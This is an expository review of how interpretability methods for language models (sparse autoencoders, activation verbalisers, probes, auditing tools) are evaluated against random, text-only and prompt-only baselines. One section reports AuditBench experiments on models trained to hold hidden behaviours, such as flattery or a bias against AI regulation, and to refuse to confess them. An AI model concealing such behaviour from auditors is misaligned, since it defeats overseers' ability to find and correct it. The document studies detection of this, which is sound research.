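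Letting the directions move doesn't improve probing accuracy. Top-1 accuracy stays about the same (0.669 and 0.659), and top-5 accuracy falls from 0.768 to 0.723. So the movement helps the SAE reconstruct and edit activations without making its individual latents better detectors of these concepts.

The latest version of the paper includes an ablation that varies the threshold. Good scores at a stricter threshold could show only so much, because even at 0.95 a latent can reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, more than three times the best random match. Only a threshold of 1, which gives the frozen decoder, stops the decoder from learning.

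Korznikov and colleagues chose a cosine of 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they started. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the cosines between its directions and their starting points were concentrated near 0.8. They suggest that SAEs may be "lazy", reducing their error through tiny adjustments without finding new directions. But when a direction's cosine with its starting point is 0.8, its new component is three quarters as long as its component along the original direction. These results fit an SAE that learns useful directions early at least as well as they fit one that learns none.

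The soft-frozen decoder beats the trained SAE on editing when more latents are active, scoring 0.78 with an average of 320 active latents. If this result holds up, it suggests that limiting how far the directions move can help editing, but it doesn't show that random directions are enough.

### From a verdict on SAEs to a verdict on the metrics

Korznikov and colleagues concluded in the February 2026 first version of their paper that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the later abstract, published for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, they conclude instead that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that SAEs have learned meaningful features.

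The experiments with frozen dictionaries support the second conclusion much better than the first, because a good score from a random baseline can't show that trained SAEs lack learned features. Both versions also report an experiment with planted features, which tests the first conclusion more directly. The three headline pairs of numbers are the same in both abstracts, even though they come from different baselines.

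The latest version also recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, score them on the same metrics and repeat the comparison with several random seeds. Korznikov and colleagues advise interpreting the gap on each metric separately instead of giving one overall verdict, which is good advice for their own headline claim too. Other researchers already train such controls routinely. For example, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses five SAEs with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones for a network that processes images.

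### Editing with only a few latents

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had already found a large gap between frozen and trained decoders in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the same kind of task that Sutter and colleagues gave to random networks. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the indirect object, "Mary".

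Makelov and colleagues describe each sentence by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and the order in which the names first appear. They then test whether a few latents are enough to change one attribute:

1. Save the activation **a**<sub>s</sub> for one sentence and the activation **a**<sub>t</sub> for another that differs only in that attribute.
2. Express both as sums of latents from the SAE.
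3. Remove some of the first sentence's latents and add some of the second's, with at most *k* changes in total.
4. Choose the changes that bring the edited activation as close as possible to **a**<sub>t</sub>.
5. Put the edited activation into the network, and check whether it outputs the same next word as it does with **a**<sub>t</sub> itself.

If *R* is the set of latents removed and *A* the set added, the fourth step looks for the smallest value of

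$$\Big\|\mathbf a_s-\sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i\mathbf d_i+\sum_{i\in A}\beta_i\mathbf d_i-\mathbf a_t\Big\|,\qquad |R\cup A|\le k,$$

where α<sub>i</sub> and β<sub>i</sub> are the latents' activations on the two sentences. Finding the best choice is too slow, so a greedy search approximates it. The search starts afresh for each sentence, so an SAE isn't penalised for using different latents for the same attribute in different sentences.

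The limit *k* on how many latents an edit may change is essential, because without it even a dense sum of random directions would allow almost any edit. Makelov and colleagues also record how much of the original activation an edit removes, because an edit could succeed trivially by replacing nearly all of it.

A dictionary built from the labels shows how well a good dictionary can do. For each value of an attribute, such as the name "Mary" in the indirect object position, it has a direction equal to the average activation over all sentences with that value, minus the overall average. An edit with this dictionary swaps just one direction for another, and the network's output agreed with the target more than 80% of the time for every attribute.

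SAEs trained on sentences from the task did worse, with two to six changes. They could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The results for the repeated name were mostly unclear, because the network often gave the target answer without any edit. SAEs trained on the same sentences but with decoders frozen at random values did much worse than these, so learned directions do matter on this test.

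However, the frozen SAEs did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general web text, which often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. This is worrying in practice because most published SAEs are trained on general text. But the comparison isn't clean. The frozen SAEs had the advantage of an encoder trained on the test sentences, while the general ones had to represent all kinds of text. Makelov and colleagues also didn't tune their SAEs thoroughly, so better-tuned ones might perform better.

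Shi and colleagues contrast this result with the near tie on RAVEL. That near tie comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which Makelov and colleagues did not test. Strictly frozen decoders did much worse than trained SAEs on RAVEL too, scoring about 0.56 at layer 12 compared with 0.72, so the two tests conflict little for this type of decoder.

Their test is still stricter in one respect, because it limits changes. RAVEL trains a mask to choose the latents, and its score doesn't depend on how many the mask selects. An SAE that spreads a city's country over hundreds of latents can therefore score as well as one that stores it in a single latent, although only the second would be easy to interpret.

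### A finding that survives a random dictionary

Sometimes a random dictionary does as well as a trained one without weakening the original finding. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, used SAEs to measure how much further training changes a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 900 examples of calling software functions.

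Their measure uses SAEs at layers 14 and 22. They recorded which latents at layer 14 fire together with which latents at layer 22 on 500 passages of text, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They compared two versions of the model by the overlap between the two sets of links, which is the number of links in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds also produce somewhat different links, so Chen and colleagues needed to know how much variation to expect. For the comparison with a random dictionary, they used the 15 pairs among six versions of the model trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. They replaced the SAE's encoder with 32,768 random directions and kept about the 50 strongest responses on each passage to match the trained SAE's sparsity. Nothing in this dictionary was learned, so it is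 a stricter control than any of the frozen SAEs above.

| | Trained SAE | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between reinforcement learning runs, average | 0.963 | 0.880 |
| Standard deviation of that overlap | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| Overlap between the original and fine-tuned models | 0.937 | 0.840 |
| Distance of the fine-tuned model from the average, in standard deviations | −15.9 | −16.4 |
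| The same for a model trained by reinforcement learning | −0.5 | −0.0 |

The random directions detect the fine-tuning as clearly as the trained SAE does, and neither shows anything unusual about the reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues therefore accept that the detection is not evidence about SAE features. But their main claim is that fine-tuning changed the network's activations by more than a second training run would, which doesn't require the latents to be real features. If anything, the random dictionary makes this claim more convincing, because the result no longer depends on how someone trained the SAE.

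This control has limits. Chen and colleagues drew only one random dictionary. The 15 pairs come from six runs, so the figure of 16 standard deviations describes the distance and is not a probability. They also found that building the links on a different type of graphics processor changes the overlap by about as much as a new training run does, and some of the comparisons with the trained SAE mixed processor types. When they rebuilt those comparisons on one type and compared the fine-tuned model with repeats of the same fine-tuning, the distance was 17.8 standard deviations, but they did not rebuild the random version.

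The trained SAE is still necessary for describing what changed. Chen and colleagues looked at links that fine-tuning removed but reinforcement learning left in place. Links carrying 63% of the lost weight led to a single latent, which fires on numbers, whitespace and markup. They suggest that the model may have learned to give less weight to boilerplate text. Random directions don't come with such descriptions, so, as they acknowledge, the random control can't test whether this one is right.

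## Can the answer be predicted from the input text alone?

An input-only predictor answers a question about a network from the text the network received, without using its activations. It is similar to a hypothesis-only classifier, which labels a sentence pair without the premise. If the predictor scores as well as an interpretability method, the method's score doesn't show that answering the question requires looking inside the network.

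This control is especially important for verbalisation, in which one language model, the verbaliser, describes in words the activations of another, the target. Suppose the target processes "United States", and we give the verbaliser the resulting activation and ask for the country's currency. If it answers "dollar", the target may have retrieved this fact, or the verbaliser may have recovered only the words "United States" from the activation and supplied the currency itself.

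### Verbalisers without activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods, using a verbaliser that starts as a copy of the target:

- Patchscopes copies the activation of the input's last token into the verbaliser while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". This needs no training. The test repeats it for every layer of the verbaliser and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the answer.
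- LIT (latent interpretation tuning) inserts the activations of all the input's tokens. It first trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activations, and it gets only one attempt.

Earlier researchers had evaluated verbalisers on six tasks that ask for facts such as a country's currency or the company that makes a product. Li and colleagues added a text-only baseline, in which the same language model receives the input text and the question but no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 and Ministral, two open models with 8 billion parameters each.

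| Task | Llama, Patchscopes | Llama, LIT | Llama, text only | Ministral, Patchscopes | Ministral, LIT | Ministral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
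| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

On average, the text-only baseline equals LIT for Llama and beats it for Ministral. Most of the gap for Ministral comes from the constellations, and without them the averages are 0.68 and 0.66. LIT does significantly better than the baseline on both athlete tasks with Llama. This advantage may have little to do with the activations, because only the first 20 tokens of an output count and LIT's training teaches the verbaliser to answer briefly.

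### Recovering the text from the activations

A verbaliser can answer from the input text only if the activations preserve that text. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. They then gave an ordinary Llama model the reconstructed text and the question.

Llama averaged 0.64 on the six tasks with the activations of all tokens, the same as with the original text. The best version averaged about 0.3 with only the last token's activation. Patchscopes averaged 0.38 with its many attempts, but only about 0.1 when limited to a single layer.

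Li and colleagues write that reconstruction always beats verbalisation when both use a single layer, but in their own results LIT stays ahead on both athlete tasks. The experiment shows that a verbaliser could reach such scores by reconstructing the text and answering from that, which researchers call text inversion, though it doesn't show that LIT works this way.

### When only one model has learned the facts

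Li and colleagues tested which model's knowledge the answers reflect by inventing people and training only the target model on their biographies. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. In the original version, these attributes fit the origin of the person's name. The shuffled version mixes the attributes up between people, and the fantasy version uses made-up names and attributes.

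LIT named the right country for 72% of the people in the original version but only 3% in the shuffled one. When the verbaliser received activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, so the answers apparently came from the names.

In the fantasy version, both methods scored zero on every attribute, although the target had learned the facts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because to answer correctly the verbaliser would have to spell an invented word it had never seen. The low scores on the shuffled version are more convincing, because its answers are ordinary words.

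Li and colleagues then also trained the verbaliser on fantasy facts, using a larger set of people. Finally, they paired that verbaliser with an ordinary Llama that had learned none of the facts. The results are averages over the six attributes.

| Which model learned the fantasy facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

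Both methods scored slightly higher in the last row than when the target had learned the facts, although a verbaliser that faithfully described the target should score zero there. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in the larger set and Patchscopes gets many guesses, but the target's knowledge still made no visible difference.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the verbaliser missed facts that were in the activations. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only about 0.25 on new people, which may not be much better than guessing either. The facts may have been hard to read from those activations.

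### What a task needs before internal access can help

Let *x* be the input text, *h* the activation and *Y* the right answer. The most that the activation can add to the text is

$$I(Y;h\mid x)=H(Y\mid x)-H(Y\mid x,h),$$

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the text alone determines the answer, both terms on the right are zero. The currency of the United States is the dollar whichever network one examines, so no activation can add anything for a reader who knows this. For internal access to help an ideal reader, the same text must have different right answers for different networks, and the activations must reveal which answer is right.

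Some testbeds meet the first condition by fine-tuning models to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of three such models with the same base model. All three received the same text, but the verbaliser gave a different answer for each, which text inversion can't explain. If the three words are equally likely, no input-only predictor can be right more than a third of the time.

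These tests still need a check for false positives. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often each secret word appeared in verbalisations for models with a different secret. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of those verbalisations, so finding "book" when it is the secret is much weaker evidence than finding a rarer word.

Another way to meet the condition is to ask what the network would have done with a different input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether the answer changed. They then tested whether the verbaliser's description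 showed if the square had caused the mistake. An earlier test with similar questions asked only whether the squares marked correct answers, which anyone can work out from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing studied natural language autoencoders, which pair a verbaliser that describes an activation in words with a second model that reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the verbaliser could do well by copying the input text. In a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, the reconstruction explained about 80% of the variance. A model that used the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description explained 64%. The 12-token version's descriptions quoted 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

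Activations can help a weaker model even when the text determines the answer. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to guess an author's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either, so someone with access to Opus would have little use for the descriptions. The verbaliser, which produced the descriptions, was first trained on descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it what to look for.

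Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable comparison in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They asked an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the final activation and 2.10 with the last 50, which was better than Qwen's own answers from the full text. This is a modest score, and a stronger model with the same text might beat it.

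### Concept detection from a word count

Methods other than verbalisers also need this control. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect 500 concepts in text and to steer a model towards them. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents for two Gemma models. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that contained each concept, and Gemma wrote ordinary passages without it. The final test also included misleading passages by GPT-4o-mini that used related words in a different sense.

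Two of the detectors use only the text. One feeds word counts to a simple classifier, and the other prompts a language model to say whether the concept is present. Detection scores are on the ranking scale where guessing gives 0.5.

For steering, another language model gives each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that leaves out the concept gets zero. Doing nothing therefore scores poorly here, unlike on RAVEL.

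| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

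Word counts alone scored 0.91, within three points of the best detector, so a score that high doesn't require access to the network. Wu and colleagues say this baseline exploits statistical biases in generated text. Some of those biases may be differences in style between GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, although the misleading passages limit how much style alone can help.

The SAE's score of 0.695 mostly reflects bad labels. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent using the training examples instead of its published label, the score rose to 0.917. They acknowledge that the labels, which language models wrote, tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But choosing a latent that was better at detection didn't improve steering. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, was also among the worst at steering.

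### The reply to AxBench

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because of those labels. They relabelled the latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with topics. A latent that fires often on posts tagged "baseball" and rarely on others gets the label "baseball". They kept at most the 50 best matches for each site and chose the steering strength for each latent separately.

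Steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents was about as effective on several sites as LoRA was in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, and its scores also rose, probably because the new labels are simpler. But the SAEs nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents. Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept, so the better labels and the choice of latents are more likely explanations for the improvement. The two results are compatible because AxBench sampled published labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen steered with the latents that best matched a known topic. Their result is good evidence that SAEs contain some directions that steer well, but it doesn't show that a typical latent does what its published label suggests. Their method also needs labelled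 data, which SAEs normally don't.

Prompting is the right baseline for methods of controlling a model. It matters less when testing whether a direction inside the network has the effect its label describes, because researchers could show that the direction has that effect even if prompting works better.

### Adding SAEs to a set of ordinary probes

For classification, the relevant alternative to an SAE may be an ordinary probe on the same activations. That probe isn't an input-only predictor, but it can show whether the SAE contributes anything. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no datasets with Gemma-2-9B. Their procedure resembles conditional probing, because it measures what SAEs add to a baseline:

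1. Train five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations.
2. Train SAE probes, which use only the latents that differ most between the two classes.
3. For each dataset, select the method that does best on validation data, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without.
4. Compare the two selected methods on test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The SAE probes didn't help on average when data were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did worse when some training labels were wrong or the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

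A weak baseline could easily have made sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes look more useful than they were. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Letting only the SAE probes use the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use it too.

Labels for latents helped Kantamneni and colleagues find a flaw in one dataset. A latent that fires mostly on punctuation scored 0.82 at distinguishing text by ChatGPT from text by people, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. An ordinary probe could have revealed the same problem, since it too responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on other text.

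SAEs did have an advantage on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, where the majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent matched the majority vote more often than logistic regression did. Kantamneni and colleagues don't judge SAEs in general by these results, and improved SAE probes might still do better.

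### Auditors who can only prompt

Many newer testbeds are language models trained to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattering users. An interpretability tool passes if it helps an auditor identify the behaviour. The matching control is an auditor who can only prompt the model and read its answers. This auditor has more information than an input-only predictor, because the model's answers can reveal the behaviour.

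In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained each model on either documents that describe its behaviour or conversations that demonstrate it, and then trained it not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten final guesses and succeeded if any was right.

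With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They use another language model to write many varied prompts, and they work without access to activations. The most effective one had the target continue raw text outside the chat format.

The results for tools that use activations depended on how the target was trained:

- On models trained with documents and with the simpler method of preventing confessions, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
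- On models trained with conversations and the same method, they made almost no difference.
- On models trained with a stronger method of preventing confessions, which also penalises them directly, they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points.

One of the behaviours was a bias against AI regulation. In one model with this bias, the agent found it in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. With each of two of the prompting tools, it found the bias in 15. Without those tools in the comparison, the case for looking inside this model would seem much stronger.

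Chat alone is hard to beat as a baseline for some of these behaviours, since a model that flatters everyone does so in ordinary conversation. An agent allowed ten guesses can also gain credit by listing common faults, so a useful extra control would be an agent that guesses without contacting the model. When a tool fails here, the cause may also be the agent using it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe runs in which an SAE pointed to the right topic, programming problems, but the agent never tested the specific behaviour.

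Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to ordinary ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether tools help predict how an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Tools that use activations clearly helped in auditing games with narrowly fine-tuned models, but on everyday behaviour, none of the three tested did better than a predictor with only the transcript. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they included an explicit causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise, which could also explain why more training didn't improve their results with the misleading squares.

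Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used a prompt-only check to decide which testbeds to use. They trained small models in seven different ways to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that almost all versions showed a given quirk about equally often when the topic came up. A language model that had not been told the quirk then tried to identify it from sample outputs. For one quirk, mentioning submarines in military contexts, the language model partly succeeded on the models trained with documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main comparison.

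In the remaining models, tools that use activations still did much better on some versions of a quirk than on others. They often did worse when the quirk was part of the model's original training than when it was added afterwards, and usually much worse when the model had learned the quirk from another model's outputs. A prompt-only auditor's failure shows that a quirk is hard to find from outputs, but a tool's success may still depend on how the model learned the quirk.

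## Do the scores track the truth when the features are planted?

Researchers can plant features as well as quirks. They can build artificial activations from directions they choose, train an SAE on those activations, and compare the dictionary it learns with those directions.

### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

An artificial activation of this kind is a sum

$$\mathbf x=\sum_i b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf f_i ,$$

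where **f**<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i*, *b*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is its strength. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 features active at a time on average and strengths close to 1. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so the settings matched the data exactly.

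In one version of the experiment, all features were equally frequent. In the other, which is closer to real networks, the frequencies had a long tail. The most common features were active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million.

| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
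| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation, while BatchTopK keeps 20 on average. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary so that each part can reconstruct the activation alone. When the features were equally frequent, a feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Korznikov and colleagues don't state a threshold for the long-tailed version, but it is presumably the same.

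Reconstruction scores barely reflected the failures. With long-tailed frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. With equal frequencies, the three types that found almost none of the planted features still explained about 67%.

The long-tailed percentages make recovery look worse than it is, because they give a feature that fires three times in a million the same weight as one that fires constantly. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. An SAE that recovered exactly the most frequent 8% of features in this distribution would cover about 55% of all firings, and one that recovered exactly the most frequent 43%, the share TopK recovered, would cover almost 99%. Whether that is good enough depends on whether one cares about rare features.

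The task is also harsh in how much the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in absolute value, so 20 active features together disturb the reading along any other direction by about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45, nearly half of what an active feature contributes. Even someone who knew the true directions and measured the activation along each one would find dozens of inactive features that looked stronger than a typical active one. For 100 equally strong features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the disturbance would be only about 0.2.

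Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, since real features are correlated. Their argument leaves out the dimension, which would tend to make the task easier. The task can't be hopeless, because TopK nearly solved the equal-frequency version. They attribute this to TopK's stricter limit on active latents. They also call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simple setup, because frozen versions of TopK stayed competitive with the trained one on Gemma. I don't think that follows, because the comparison on Gemma relies on the same proxy scores that the results from frozen dictionaries had given reason to doubt.

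### The score that chance gives

One can find each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent and average these values, instead of counting recovered features. A random dictionary scores above zero on this measure, and its score is easy to calculate.

Suppose a feature points along the first coordinate axis. Its cosine with a random direction of length 1 is then just that direction's first coordinate. The squares of the 100 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/100. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its distribution is close to normal. The number of the 3,200 directions that we should expect above a given cosine is

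$$3{,}200\times P(Z>10x),$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable and *x* is the cosine. This gives 4.3 directions above 0.30, 0.7 above 0.35 and 0.1 above 0.40, so the best one is usually somewhere between 0.30 and 0.40. With the exact distribution of the cosine instead of the normal one, the average comes to 0.35.

The same calculation for other sizes gives these floors:

| Random directions | Dimensions | Average best cosine with a feature |
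|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.35 |
| 320,000 | 100 | 0.44 |
| 3,200 | 768 | 0.13 |
| 3,200 | 2,304 | 0.07 |
| 73,728 | 2,304 | 0.09 |

The dimension affects the floor far more than the size of the dictionary does. Making the dictionary a hundred times larger raises the floor from 0.35 to 0.44, while increasing the dimension from 100 to 2,304 cuts it to a fifth.

An average cosine can't be interpreted without a random dictionary's score for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their SAEs on artificial activations in 768 dimensions, where a Matryoshka SAE averaged 0.31. That is more than twice the chance level there, so the SAE had learned something about the features. In their 100-dimensional experiment, 0.31 would have been below the score of a random dictionary.

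Counting the features recovered above a threshold avoids this problem. In 100 dimensions, the probability that any of 3,200 random directions has a cosine above 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻¹⁸. But whether a feature passes the threshold can depend on the random seed. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on synthetic data with three seeds. 55% of the features passed the standard threshold with some seeds but not others, although the average best cosine changed by at most 0.0054. It seems sensible to report both measures, and to include the chance level for the average.

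Explained variance has a floor too, and it is surprisingly high. Take any activation in 100 dimensions and pick the 20 of 3,200 random directions that are closest to it. Their cosines with the activation average about 0.28. When one adds them up, the parts along the activation reinforce each other and the other parts mostly don't, so the sum explains a share of about

$$\frac{(20\times0.28)^2}{(20\times0.28)^2+20\,(1-0.28^2)}\approx\frac{31}{31+18}\approx0.63 .$$

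So a dictionary unrelated to the planted features could explain about 63% of the variance without any training. Korznikov and colleagues report no such baseline for this experiment. Compared with that 63%, the 67% explained by the three failing SAE types looks much less impressive, and it is less puzzling that they recovered almost none of the features.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a more realistic testbed. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Individual features fire in 0.05% to 40% of activations.

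The features also depend on one another. Two thirds of them form 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, much as a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. Features with the same parent never fire together. There are also some weaker random correlations among the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assume that real networks also have more features than any SAE has latents. They compare an SAE with the truth in two ways:

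- **MCC** pairs each latent with a different feature so that the cosines are as high as possible overall, and averages their absolute values. It measures whether the directions are right.
- **F1** takes the feature closest to each latent and measures how well the latent's firing predicts the feature's firing.

They also give an exact formula for the best absolute cosine between random directions, which comes to about 0.15 here. That is roughly the chance level for MCC. (They offer √(ln *N*/*D*) as a shortcut for *N* directions in *D* dimensions, but it gives only 0.11 here. There should be a 2 before the logarithm, which gives 0.16.)

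None of the five SAE types tested came close to a perfect score, even though the data match the SAEs' assumptions exactly. The best F1 was about 0.88, while ordinary probes trained with labels averaged 0.97 on the same activations. The information is therefore in the activations, and the SAEs must be missing it.

Matching Pursuit SAEs show that good reconstruction can come with bad features. They choose their latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. In the testbed, they explained the most variance but did poorly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more of the variance while their MCC and F1 fell. This is expected from the calculation with random directions, because when a dictionary has many directions in few dimensions, a well-chosen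 set of them can fit almost any vector.

### An audit of the usual scores

In May 2026, Chanin used this testbed to audit SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE scores. It includes sparse probing, RAVEL and the auto-interpretability score, as well as two scores that work by deleting latents:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased probe. For instance, if all the doctors in its training texts are men and everyone else is a woman, the probe can recognise doctors by their gender. One then deletes the *N* latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back on balanced texts.
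- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses probes for several related classes, such as four professions. One deletes the *N* latents that matter most to one probe, and measures how much more accuracy that probe loses than the others do.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A typical probing task is to tell whether feature 1,347 is firing. Auto-interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so the audit can't show whether those two scores track the truth.

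Four other SAEs served as reference points. Two had random weights, and one was a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The fourth was an oracle whose dictionary was the first 4,096 true directions and whose code was the exact strengths, so its MCC and F1 were both 1.

The tasks also included a negative control. An SAE with 4,096 latents should mostly learn the 4,096 most frequent features, so some tasks used rarer features, and scores on those tasks shouldn't rise with the quality of the SAE. The table gives each score's rank correlation with MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A correlation of 1 means that the score ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, and 0 means that it is uninformative about that order.

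| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, features in the dictionary | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, features outside it | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, features in the dictionary | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features outside it | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, features in the dictionary | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The columns stand for 1, 4 and 16 latents in sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 deleted latents in TPP and SCR.

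Sparse probing does best. Its score tracks MCC for features in the dictionary and is mostly unaffected by the others. But with 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detects a single feature with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79, so above a certain quality the score doesn't distinguish good SAEs from better ones.

TPP fails its negative control at every setting because it tracks the truth better for features the SAE shouldn't contain than for features it should. With 10 deleted latents, the usual setting, it is uninformative about the features the SAE should contain.

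SCR gives the strangest results. With 10 deleted latents, it has a fairly high correlation of 0.65, yet the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500, better SAEs tend to score worse. One likely reason is that the oracle represents the unwanted attribute with only one or two latents. Deleting ten removes those and at least eight unrelated ones, while an SAE that spreads the attribute over ten latents loses only those ten. This would also explain why SCR gets worse as more latents are deleted.

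Without an oracle, the correlation of 0.65 would have looked reassuring. If the right answer doesn't get the top score, people who optimise for that score will eventually move away from the right answer.

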